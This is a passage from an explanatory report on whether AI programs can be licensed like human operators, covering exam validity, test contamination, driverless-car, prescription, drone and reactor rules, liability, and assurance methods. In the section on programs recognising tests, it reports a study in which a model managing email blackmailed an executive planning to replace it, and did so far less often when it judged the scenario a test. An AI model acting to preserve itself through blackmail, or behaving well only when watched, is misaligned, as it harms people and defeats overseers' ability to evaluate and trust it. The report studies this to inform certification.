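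Licensing questions did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 examination questions about the same conditions, and the models usually passed. Yet in several cases where a model scored above 80 per cent, the people using it succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. A multiple-choice question gives the candidate the relevant facts, already selected. Doctors learn to get those facts from patients during their training, so an examination for doctors can leave this skill out. When the candidate is a program, leaving it out means the examination lacks what *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls content validity, which requires a test's tasks to represent all the important parts of what it measures.

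The study is limited because its participants were acting rather than ill, and its models date from 2024. No participants talked to a human doctor through the same chat window, so the results don't show how much of the loss a licensed doctor would have avoided. But the models had one weakness that didn't depend on the participants. When given every fact, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases but chose the right course of action, which matters more to a patient, in only 56.3 per cent.

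Evidence from real patients is scarcer. In June 2026 Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reported a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care in Kenya. The researchers assigned 103 of them to work with or without GPT-4o, which read their notes and offered advice automatically. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but chance could explain either difference. Expert reviewers did judge the officers' notes and treatment plans to be better with AI.

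Those reviewers also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the system's most serious warnings. They rated 92 per cent as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of these cases, and the reviewers thought most of the officers' decisions on whether to follow it were unjustified. Patients might have done better if officers had followed the advice more often. But officers could also reject the unsafe advice, and nobody would be there to do so if a program were licensed to practise alone. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths, would require more than 100,000 patients.

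The trial shows that a model can be a reasonably safe assistant in well-run clinics. It provides little evidence about whether the same model could replace the clinical officer, and a high examination score doesn't supply the missing evidence.

Examinations for pilots and reactor operators are harder to pass on book knowledge alone. A language model with a perfect score on the NRC's written paper would still have to complete the walkthrough tasks and manage emergencies in the simulator. Kane thinks direct tests of performance work best for narrow jobs, such as operating a particular kind of equipment, and a reactor operator's job is narrow because the licence covers a single plant. A performance test would be better evidence about a program than a multiple-choice paper, but the examiner would see only a few emergencies and assume that the program could handle the others as a person would.

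### When the questions are familiar

Examination boards worry about candidates who have seen the questions beforehand. Margolis and colleagues warn that this undermines any conclusion drawn from the score, and boards respond with new questions, identity checks and surveillance. A language model can have the same advantage without anyone intending to cheat, because developers train models on enormous collections of text that may include old examination questions with their answers.

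Suppose a program has memorised the answers to 60 per cent of the questions on a paper and can answer 70 per cent of the others. It would score 60 + 0.7 × 40, or 88 per cent, which is enough to pass the reactor operators' written examination. If all the questions were new, it would score 70 per cent and fail.

One way to detect whether a model is retrieving text from its training is to ask the same question in different words. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), a consistent difference in performance between versions with the same meaning suggests that it is.

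Bedi and colleagues tried a harsher change in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They replaced the correct option in 68 medical examination questions with "None of the other answers". A model that understood the problem should reject the remaining options, while one that had learned to associate certain words with a certain answer would no longer have that answer to choose. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by about 9 percentage points and Llama 3.3's by about 38.

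Memorised questions are only one possible explanation for the fall of 38 points, because people may also find "none of the other answers" harder than an ordinary option. The fall is still too large for an authority to ignore, since patients don't come with a list of diagnoses that includes the correct one. The difference between the models is encouraging because it suggests that some depend much less on familiar wording.

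An authority could write fresh questions for every examination and keep them secret. It would also have to run the program on its own computers, because if the program ran on the company's servers, the company would receive every question during the first sitting and could train the next version on them.

### When the program recognises the test

Machines have behaved differently under test before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched on the full emission controls for the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model may learn from its training data to recognise tests without anyone planning it.

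In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was equivalent to picking out the test from a pair, one of each kind, about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model behaves differently when it does so. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, put Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at an invented firm, where it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The researchers asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of cases when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote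 that it was in a test.

These figures don't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because something else in a run could have affected both. The situation was also invented, so 55.1 per cent isn't an estimate of what the model would do in a real office. But if the difference is genuine, an examiner whose tests the model always recognised would underestimate its misconduct more than eightfold, and running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

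People also behave better when someone is watching. A captain who normally rushes a checklist will probably read it in full during a line check. Airlines can accept this because a check is mainly a test of skill, and a captain who can't land well in a crosswind won't gain that ability because a check pilot is aboard. Captains also have a strong reason to fly safely on every other day, since their own lives are at risk. Airlines rely on flight recorders, first officers and confidential reports to catch habits that slip between checks.

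A program's ability to pass a test is also some evidence of skill. But its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence than a captain's of how it will behave afterwards, because it has no life to lose and may not have a captain's other reasons to be careful. This concern applies mainly to general-purpose language models. A small network that recommends a cruising altitude has no obvious way to distinguish a test from an ordinary flight, though its developers could still tune it to the test.

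### A million simulated examinations

Supporters of testing machines like people have a good reply to much of this. Kane's remedy for performance that varies between tasks is to observe many more tasks, which would cost too much for lawyers but not for software. A program could sit a million simulated examinations, each with a different emergency. Testers could also put programs that failed into simulated service to see whether they do worse than those that passed, which no licensing board can do with people.

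But repeating a test does not make it more varied. Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model that played the patient, and ran each scenario ten times with each of the three assistants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, the choice of action was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, so nine of the ten conversations added almost no information.

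The simulated patients also made the test too easy. They named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with under 34.5 per cent for real people, and their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. A developer could not have relied on them to find the dangerous cases. One possible reason for the difference is that a model playing a patient is given the whole scenario and describes it clearly, while a frightened person may forget to mention an important symptom.

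A simulation must also include the kinds of emergency that happen in reality. By the 3/*n* rule, a million simulated emergencies without a failure would put the failure rate below three in a million, but only for emergencies like those in the simulator. Suppose one real emergency in 1,000 is of a kind the designers left out, and the program mishandles half of these. It will then fail in at least one real emergency in 2,000, about 170 times the upper limit that the test seemed to set.

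Regulators already trust simulators for some purposes, including training pilots and reactor operators. Engineers can check these simulators against measurements from the real aircraft or reactor. But many operators' jobs also involve passengers, colleagues or other drivers, and simulated people are harder to check, as Bean and colleagues' simulated patients show.

Before counting simulated examinations towards a licence, an authority could ask the developer to use the results to predict how often and in which situations the program would fail in a supervised trial. If the predictions were accurate, the authority would have grounds to rely on the simulator for similar conditions. Rare emergencies would remain a problem, because a trial of reasonable length might not include any.

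## Where has the law already put a program in the operator's place?

Under a 2017 Texas law, an automated driving system "is considered to be licensed to operate the vehicle" whenever it is switched on, without an examiner testing it first. The law also makes the system's owner the operator for traffic offences, so that the police have someone to ticket. Florida's 2019 law instead names the driving system itself as the operator. Both states were fixing a drafting problem, because traffic codes assume that somebody is driving, and neither law addresses how well the program drives.

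Other authorities have asked for evidence, but mostly from a company.

### What NHTSA told Google

In the United States, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, sets standards for vehicles, and the states license drivers. In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how those standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals, since many of them mention a driver. NHTSA agreed in *Interpretation ID* (2016) to treat Google's driving system as the driver. If no occupant can drive the car, it reasoned, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

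NHTSA's letter to Google covered only the design Google had described, and the agency could change or revoke it if new facts came to light. IEEE Spectrum's *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver* reported the letter much more broadly, as a decision that a computer system could be the legal driver of a car.

NHTSA treated Google's self-driving system as the driver, but that did not mean the car met federal safety standards. One standard requires a foot control for the brakes, which the system could not use, so Google would need a new rule or an exemption. Another requires warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that the system was the driver here too, but it had no way to test whether a light was visible to a computer. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards, so without a test it could not check Google's claim that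 the car complied.

The letter did not deal with driving skill, which is normally the states' job. A driverless car could meet every federal standard and be deemed licensed in Texas without any official checking whether it could drive. Texas partly closed this gap in 2025 with a law requiring companies that run driverless vehicles commercially to get state authorisation. The company certifies, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. The state can suspend or revoke the authorisation, but it still relies heavily on the company's own statements.

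### California's permits and police notices

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that resemble the staged licences researchers have proposed. A manufacturer first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to carry the public. It must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

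The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out the full rules in its *Order to Adopt*. The manufacturer must describe its safety case, including evidence on the AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation. It must also state the conditions in which the car can drive and hand over records of collisions, hard braking and cars that stopped and could not continue. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case. The rules do not include a driving test with a state examiner.

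Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety, much like a pilot's 1,500 hours. The Michigan researchers' figures imply that people crash about once every 330,000 miles. A program that crashed five times as often would still have a 47 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. The department therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case, which the manufacturer writes.

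A permit does not expire, while a reactor operator's licence lasts six years. The manufacturer needs new approval before it expands to another area or type of road, adds a vehicle model, changes its operating hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. These changes do not include a new version of the driving software, so the release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses in 2025 would apparently not have needed approval under these rules.

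Until recently, California police who saw a driverless car break a traffic law had nobody to ticket. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had to let it go. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thinks the car put people at risk.

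A notice is not a ticket and carries no fine under the new rules. Under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. According to the DMV's statement in The Washington Times (2026), the department then investigates and decides what the manufacturer should fix. If the manufacturer can't fix it, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit.

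The lack of a fine probably matters less than it seems, because a traffic fine would be trivial to a company of Waymo's size. A notice is more useful as information, since one car's mistake is evidence about every car running the same software. But the DMV can't count notices as it counts a motorist's penalty points. A Californian who collects four points in a year can lose their licence. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in autumn 2025, drives as far in a year as 8,000 motorists who each drive 13,000 miles, so it would soon have four points however well it drove. The department would need to calculate violations per mile, which it can do from manufacturers' quarterly mileage reports, and look for repeats of the same violation.

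The DMV has more choices with a fleet than with a human driver. It can cut the number of cars, keep them off certain roads, limit their hours, or require a human in each one. The order that took Waymo off California's freeways in November 2026 was a restriction of this kind. If the department finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once and hold a hearing afterwards. It can also immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall.

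Some of the rules address problems from San Francisco's power cut, when emergency dispatchers struggled to get help from Waymo. Companies must now answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. They must also tell their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's request.

A manufacturer has to show that it can pay court judgments of up to $5 million for injuries and damage, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. Robotaxi companies also need a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

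### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than California's rules in specifying how well a program should drive. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already apply nearly the same wording to people, who commit the offence of careless driving if they drive below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

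This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, although nobody publishes crash rates for careful drivers alone. Suppose drunk, distracted and speeding drivers cover a tenth of all miles but cause half the injury crashes. The other drivers cause the other half over nine tenths of the miles, so their crash rate is 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent of the average. A program that matched the average driver would crash about 1.8 times as often as those drivers. The result depends heavily on who counts as careful, which the government will have to decide when it sets a measurable standard.

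The Act makes a company answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives. If the vehicle carries nobody who could take over, a licensed company, which the Act calls an "operator", must also oversee its journeys. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take control when it properly signals them to.

The authorities can fine a company, order it to correct a problem, and suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is a crime. Under a 2018 law, the vehicle's insurer pays crash victims first and can then try to recover the money, so victims do not have to wait for a decision on which company was at fault. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

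The European Union approves the driving system as part of the vehicle, before the vehicle can go on sale. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes how this approval has changed. Under older rules, a vehicle only had to pass a few set tests. Newer rules for automated driving set requirements across a whole range of conditions without limiting what the tester may try, and authorities can retest vehicles already on the market. This process still certifies the driving system as software, but it has adopted unpredictable tests and later checks from the licensing of people.

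### Prescriptions without a prescriber

In American medicine, too, the Food and Drug Administration clears medical devices, including software, and state boards license clinicians. So far, programs that make medical decisions have mainly gone through the FDA. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those without. Its maker carries malpractice insurance for it. Certification suited IDx-DR because the program answers one question, and experts could check its answers.

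Renewing a prescription is closer to a clinician's whole job. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which a program from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctronic works under an agreement that relaxes some rules for a limited time, and Utah did not give the program a medical licence. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy make such agreements while a company tests an AI product.

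The trial covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, excluding pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The program can only renew a prescription that a clinician has already written. Patients pay $4 and answer questions about their health, and the program refers doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the program can act alone. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the program's decisions.

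Those 250 checks are a sensible start, but they could easily miss an uncommon error. A program that made a dangerous mistake in one out of 200 renewals would have a 29 per cent chance of making none in the 250 checked. The check is weaker still if the doctor sees the program's answer first and tends to agree with it. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes a simple remedy from another setting, in which judges write down their own reasoning before they see a computer's risk score. Utah's reviewers could likewise decide on each renewal before they see the program's answer.

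When the trial began, the main published result came from Doctronic itself. Its program's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. But urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs, and agreement with a clinician does not measure what happened to the patient. A bad renewal can take months to cause harm, for example if a drug slowly damages the kidneys, so a useful result from Utah would have to include patients' health well after the renewal.

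A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, would go further than Utah by letting an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The system would need authorisation from the state concerned and clearance from the Food and Drug Administration as a device, so the bill combines licensing with certification. Representative David Schweikert introduced it in January 2025. It has not become law, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if this Congress does not pass it.

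Some doctors and researchers want clinical AI to be licensed. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (JAMA Internal Medicine), Bressman and colleagues argue that clinical AI is starting to do work that people need a licence to do. They also argue that device rules fit it badly, because a device's maker states what it is for, while users may ask a general medical program almost anything. They would adapt the steps of a medical career, including tests of competence, a defined scope of practice and continued oversight. Rajpurkar and Topol proposed a similar pathway in The Lancet in 2025, modelled on how doctors train and qualify.

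These proposals would need a narrower licence than a doctor's. An American medical licence is general, so a skin specialist could legally perform heart surgery. The doctor's own judgement, hospitals and insurers prevent this. A program may lack that judgement, so its licence would have to state its limits. Not all states are moving in this direction. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation.

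### Aircraft that can land themselves

Aviation regulators have allowed a program to do a pilot's entire job, but only in an emergency. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland on a small aircraft, the Piper M600. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can turn Autoland on with a button, or it can turn on automatically. It selects an airport, broadcasts the plan over the radio, lands and stops the engine.

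The FAA approved Autoland as equipment, in keeping with its principle that AI is not a person, and the system holds no pilot's certificate. Autoland was also easier to justify than a system that would replace a healthy pilot. When no pilot can fly, the alternative is usually a crash, so even an imperfect landing system saves lives, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable if the system were used on every ordinary flight.

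The human pilot in command kept final authority in Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025. A King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Autoland turned on automatically. According to the company that ran the aircraft, the pilots were conscious and chose to let the system finish the landing.

### Drones without pilots' licences

Drone rules may be the first in American aviation to stop requiring a licensed pilot for routine commercial flights. The current rules, Part 107, require a person with a remote pilot certificate to keep the drone in sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly farther. In November 2026, for example, the FAA allowed Skyways to fly an autonomous aircraft from Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range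 Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026).

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from fixed, access-controlled sites. Nobody would need a pilot's certificate. Instead, a company would hold a permit or a certificate, depending on the risk, and appoint an operations supervisor responsible for all its flights. Flight coordinators would watch the drones and step in if necessary, but software would do most of the flying. The drone's manufacturer would declare that it meets accepted industry standards.

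The proposal divides the pilot's duties among a company, two kinds of employee and a manufacturer, rather than transferring the pilot's licence to the program. The FAA would not examine anyone's flying. This is reasonable for a light drone over farmland, where the height limit and the choice of route prevent most of the harm. It is harder to defend for the largest aircraft in the proposal, which could weigh 1,320 pounds.

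Part 108 is not yet law. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July, without making its contents public. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before its deadline. The final rule could treat pilots' licences differently from the proposal.

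### Reactors that need less from people

Part 53 is a new set of rules for advanced reactors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in October 2024 and finalized in 2026. It does not go as far as allowing reactors to run without licensed operators, though people sometimes describe it that way.

The proposal divided plants by whether anyone has to act to keep an accident's radiation within limits. If people have to act, the plant needs operators individually licensed by the NRC. If the plant's design is enough, the company can use "generally licensed" operators. The company trains and tests these operators under a programme the NRC has approved, without the NRC examining each one. One of them must always be monitoring the plant and able to shut it down.

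The requirement is relaxed because of the reactor's physics, not the skill of a program. If a small reactor cools itself after any fault, its operators have little to do, whether human or program. German designers' thirty-minute rule has the same rationale, and Part 53 in effect extends the thirty minutes indefinitely for some plants. American law would in any case make it hard to license a program, since the Atomic Energy Act defines an operator as an individual who manipulates the controls.

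Across these sectors, a company almost always holds the main permission.

| System | Who holds the permission | What the authority examines | Who answers for failures | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, California | Manufacturer | Safety case and test record | Manufacturer | State DMV |
| Self-driving car, Britain (from 2027) | Company behind the driving system | Whether the car drives safely and legally | Insurer first, then the company | Government |
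| Prescription renewals, Utah | Doctronic | Company's evidence, then early renewals | Doctronic and its insurer | State AI office |
| Autoland | Manufacturer | Design and tests of the equipment | Manufacturer, or the pilot if able to act | FAA |
| Drones, proposed Part 108 | Company flying them | Company's procedures and manufacturer's declaration | Company | FAA |
| Self-protecting reactor, Part 53 | Power company, with general licences for staff | Plant design and training programme | Company and staff | NRC |

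### When the operator cannot be punished

A program has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so somebody else has to answer for what it does.

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility means the duties that come with a job. Causal responsibility means having helped cause something. Legal responsibility means having to pay or face punishment, and moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone usually has all four.

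When a program has the job of driving and causes a crash, a company or a person, rather than the program, has to carry the legal responsibility. Moral responsibility may be hard to assign to anyone, because one firm collected the data, another wrote the software tools, and a third trained the model, and each may have followed good practice. Philosophers and lawyers call this a "responsibility gap".

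In practice, blame often falls on the person closest to the system. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The driving system had failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. As Htin recounts, Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

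Htin calls someone in this position a "liability sponge", and Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink". Htin argues that people lose concentration when they watch a system that almost always works, so a law that relies on their constant attention requires something they cannot reliably do. A company therefore should not have treated one bored employee as a strong safeguard, although this does not excuse streaming a show at the wheel.

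Remote assistants could be the next to take the blame. The Waymo assistant who gave the wrong answer about a school bus made an obvious mistake, but Waymo had designed a system in which one such answer could send a car past children. Under California's rules, the DMV can act against a manufacturer's permit because of what an employee or contractor did, so a company cannot protect its permit by blaming the assistant.

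Authorities can punish companies too, as they did with Cruise after its car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. California suspended the company's permits within weeks. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine. All three payments were for incomplete or false reports about the crash, not for the way the car drove. Authorities could deal with the reports in the ordinary way because people at Cruise had written them, but the law gave them no equally simple way to deal with the driving.

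### Widen and Koopman's duty of care

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, who thinks a driving test is not enough for a self-driving car, have proposed a new kind of claim for crash victims. It is easiest to understand by comparison with the two kinds they can already make.

The first is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. American courts often explain it with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

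*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a company could correct a fault in its whole fleet for $400,000, and the fault has a one in ten chance of causing a $5 million injury. The expected loss is $500,000, which is more than the correction would cost, so failing to correct the fault would be negligent. Htin points out that a company can often repair software remotely, which keeps the cost small and justifies expecting a quick repair. But this comparison is hard to make for a neural network before it fails, because nobody knows the probability of an injury, and it may be unclear which precaution would have worked.

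The second kind of claim is that the product was defective. A victim who says the design was at fault often has to show that a safer design was possible, which can require experts, access to the company's records and years of argument. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 death involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The jury set the family's losses at $129 million, assigned a third of that to Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict came six years after the death, and few lawyers could afford to spend that long on a case over a smaller injury, such as a broken wrist.

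In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), Widen and Koopman propose that a "computer driver" should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. A court would ask whether a person who drove as the car did would have been negligent. If so, the manufacturer would have to pay, and the victim could make the case without examining the software.

Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's wrist. In a claim about the car's design, the cyclist's experts might have to explain why a network with millions of weights misread the light, which may be impossible. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, a video of the car running the light would be enough. Courts would judge the driving as they have for a century, without having to examine the part of a learned system that is hardest to inspect.

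The proposal also covers cars that pass control between a program and a person. When the car asks the person to take over, the computer driver would remain responsible for at least ten seconds, or longer if the person reasonably needs it. A car going 65 miles per hour covers about 950 feet in that time. Ten seconds is also more than twice as long as Boeing allowed for 737 MAX pilots to respond. The rule would discourage a company from handing control back just before a crash and then blaming the person.

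A human standard may be too lenient for a machine. A car with radar can detect a pedestrian in darkness where a person would see nothing, so a court applying that standard could excuse the car for a crash it should have prevented. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott has argued that once programs are safer than people, courts should compare them with a reasonable computer instead. Widen and Koopman's rule can still work as a minimum, since a victim could also argue that the car was a defective product if its radar should have detected them.

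A fleet that had prevented hundreds of injuries could still have to pay for a crash that a careful person would have avoided, just as people with twenty years of safe driving pay when they run a red light. Manufacturers might complain that the rule ignores their overall record, but a safer fleet would still pay less. If it has a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, and courts find fault equally often, it will have roughly a fifth of the costs. The bigger change is that one company would pay for the whole fleet, where thousands of motorists' insurers used to share the cost, so a small company could go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid. California's $5 million requirement would cover little of the damage from a fault that affected every car.

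Comparing a program with a person also works only for tasks that people already do and that courts know how to judge. Driving is one such task, and so is renewing a prescription, since courts have long experience of judging what a reasonable doctor would check. Htin gives the example of a program that finds tumours from patterns no doctor can see. If the program missed a tumour, the rule would offer little help, because nobody can say what a careful human would have done with those patterns.

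Under the rule, courts also judge one car at a time. In the San Francisco power cut, a cautious person who stopped at a dark junction and waited for advice might have been slow but not negligent. A court that compared each car with a careful driver might excuse every stop, even the one that delayed an ambulance. The more serious question would be whether Waymo should have foreseen that so many cars would need help at once. No human driver has had to answer that question, because it concerns how a company runs a fleet.

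## How could methods built for fallible people be used to certify AI?

Engineers who design for fallible people limit how much depends on those people and where they may work. They also check that people are fit to work, retest them, and pair them with a colleague. Each of these measures has a counterpart for AI.

| Allowance for people | Counterpart for AI | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
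| Limited credit for an operator's response | A cap on how much safety may rest on the AI | Well |
| Restricted licence | Operational design domain | Well, if the system can tell when it is leaving the domain |
| Fitness for duty | Monitoring while the AI runs | Partly, because nobody has a full list of symptoms |
| Recurrent checks | Retests after updates and at intervals | Well, but at a high cost |
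| Second crew member | Independent monitor | Well, if the monitor is simple and a safe fallback exists |

### A cap on how much rests on the AI

An authority could cap the risk reduction credited to an AI at a factor of ten, as chemical plants usually do for an operator's response to an alarm. Suppose a plant has to reduce a risk by a factor of 1,000, and tests suggest that its AI fails once in 1,000 demands. Based on those results, the AI could provide the whole reduction, but under the cap, conventional equipment would have to provide the remaining factor of 100.

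The cap limits the harm if the tests were misleading. If the AI really fails one time in five, then without the cap accidents will be 200 times as frequent as planned, but with it they will be only twice as frequent.

This allowance transfers well to AI because it covers whatever the analyst doesn't know, and analysts know less about a learned program than about a trained operator. IEC 61511 already sets a similar cap for machines, limiting the credit for a plant's ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk. The value used for people reflects experience in control rooms, so an authority would have to choose a new one for each kind of AI task.

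In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general case for relying on AI as little as possible. They argue that testing alone gives limited confidence, because if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about even. Aircraft engineers gain the extra confidence they need by understanding the design in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can yet understand a neural network that well, so they would give it little or no assurance "credit" (the extent to which a safety argument relies on it) and surround it with simpler parts that engineers do understand.

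In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) also want authorities to judge the whole system. They point out that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a particular aircraft. They know of no accident to a modern aircraft that happened because software failed to meet its safety requirements. In the accidents that involved software, such as those of the 737 MAX, the requirements themselves were wrong. A thorough examination of a network on its own would not find that kind of mistake.

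### Restrictions that the machine can recognise

A pilot barred from night flying can tell when it is getting dark, but an authority would need evidence that a restricted AI can recognise its own limits.

The restriction is easiest to enforce when conventional equipment can check it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that must stay inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can measure its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the edge.

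Designers can sometimes change the job to make a check possible. A driverless shuttle bus in ordinary traffic has to recognise cyclists and pedestrians, but one on an isolated track does not.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the operational design domain into smaller "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple backup. In dense traffic, the backup could be a forward-looking radar that triggers the brakes. On a motorway, it could use cameras to look farther ahead and adjust the speed. Another device would recognise which kind of road the car was on and select the backup. That device would need strong evidence of its own, because a car that mistook a motorway for a traffic jam would have the wrong protection. Under evidence-based licensure, which widens a machine's permission one condition at a time, a new condition might therefore need a new backup as well as new test results.

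### Fitness for duty

Dirty cameras and inputs unlike its training data can impair a program, much as alcohol and fatigue impair a person. These problems can arise at any moment, and the equivalent of a medical examination every two years would miss them, so the program's fitness has to be checked continuously.

One option is to monitor the AI's confidence in its own answers. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, notes that confidence estimates become less reliable when the data change, which is when an independent check is needed most. People have a similar weakness. Tired pilots, for example, often underestimate how tired they are.

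An outside check can use facts that the AI did not supply. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA by engineers at Honeywell and SRI International, describes such a check for self-driving cars. A car can use its satellite position and a map to work out that there should be a petrol station on its left and a mailbox on its right. If the vision system reports neither, something is wrong with it. If it reports both, it is working to some extent, but this does not show that it would detect a child.

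Companies can also count small lapses before they turn into accidents. For example, a car might be required to stay at least one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be faulty, but if the whole fleet does, the software or the safety case probably needs correcting. Engineers call such measures safety performance indicators, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for them.

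Fitness checks for people transfer only partly to AI. Doctors know which illnesses make pilots dangerous, but engineers are still learning what impairs a neural network, so a program can pass every check they have devised and still misread an image.

### Retests after updates

A frozen program, unlike a captain, changes only when someone updates it, so the obvious time to retest it is after an update. Periodic tests are still useful because conditions change, as when new kinds of vehicle appear or sensors wear out.

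The main obstacle is cost. In the opinion essay *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, Rivera and Dietrich (2020) write that certifying aircraft software often takes years and millions of dollars, while some cars receive new software every couple of weeks. They worry that slow approval would keep safety improvements out of aircraft. But the faulty Waymo update is a reason not to make approval too quick.

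A new pilot gains privileges with experience, and a fleet could too. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method for this called bootstrapping. Suppose engineers have examined a system's design and are 95 per cent confident that it has no dangerous faults. On cautious assumptions, *n* hours of testing without a failure then make about 10*n* further hours without a failure likely. A test of 10,000 hours could justify 100,000 hours of service, which might cover a small fleet's first year. That year's record would then help justify a larger fleet.

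The method works only if engineers have good reason to be confident at the start, and with a learned program they usually don't. It also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which may no longer be true after an update. The method is therefore better suited to the conventional equipment around an AI than to the AI itself.

### A second crew member made of software

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors. Runtime assurance does something similar with software. One of its best-known successes was saving a human pilot.

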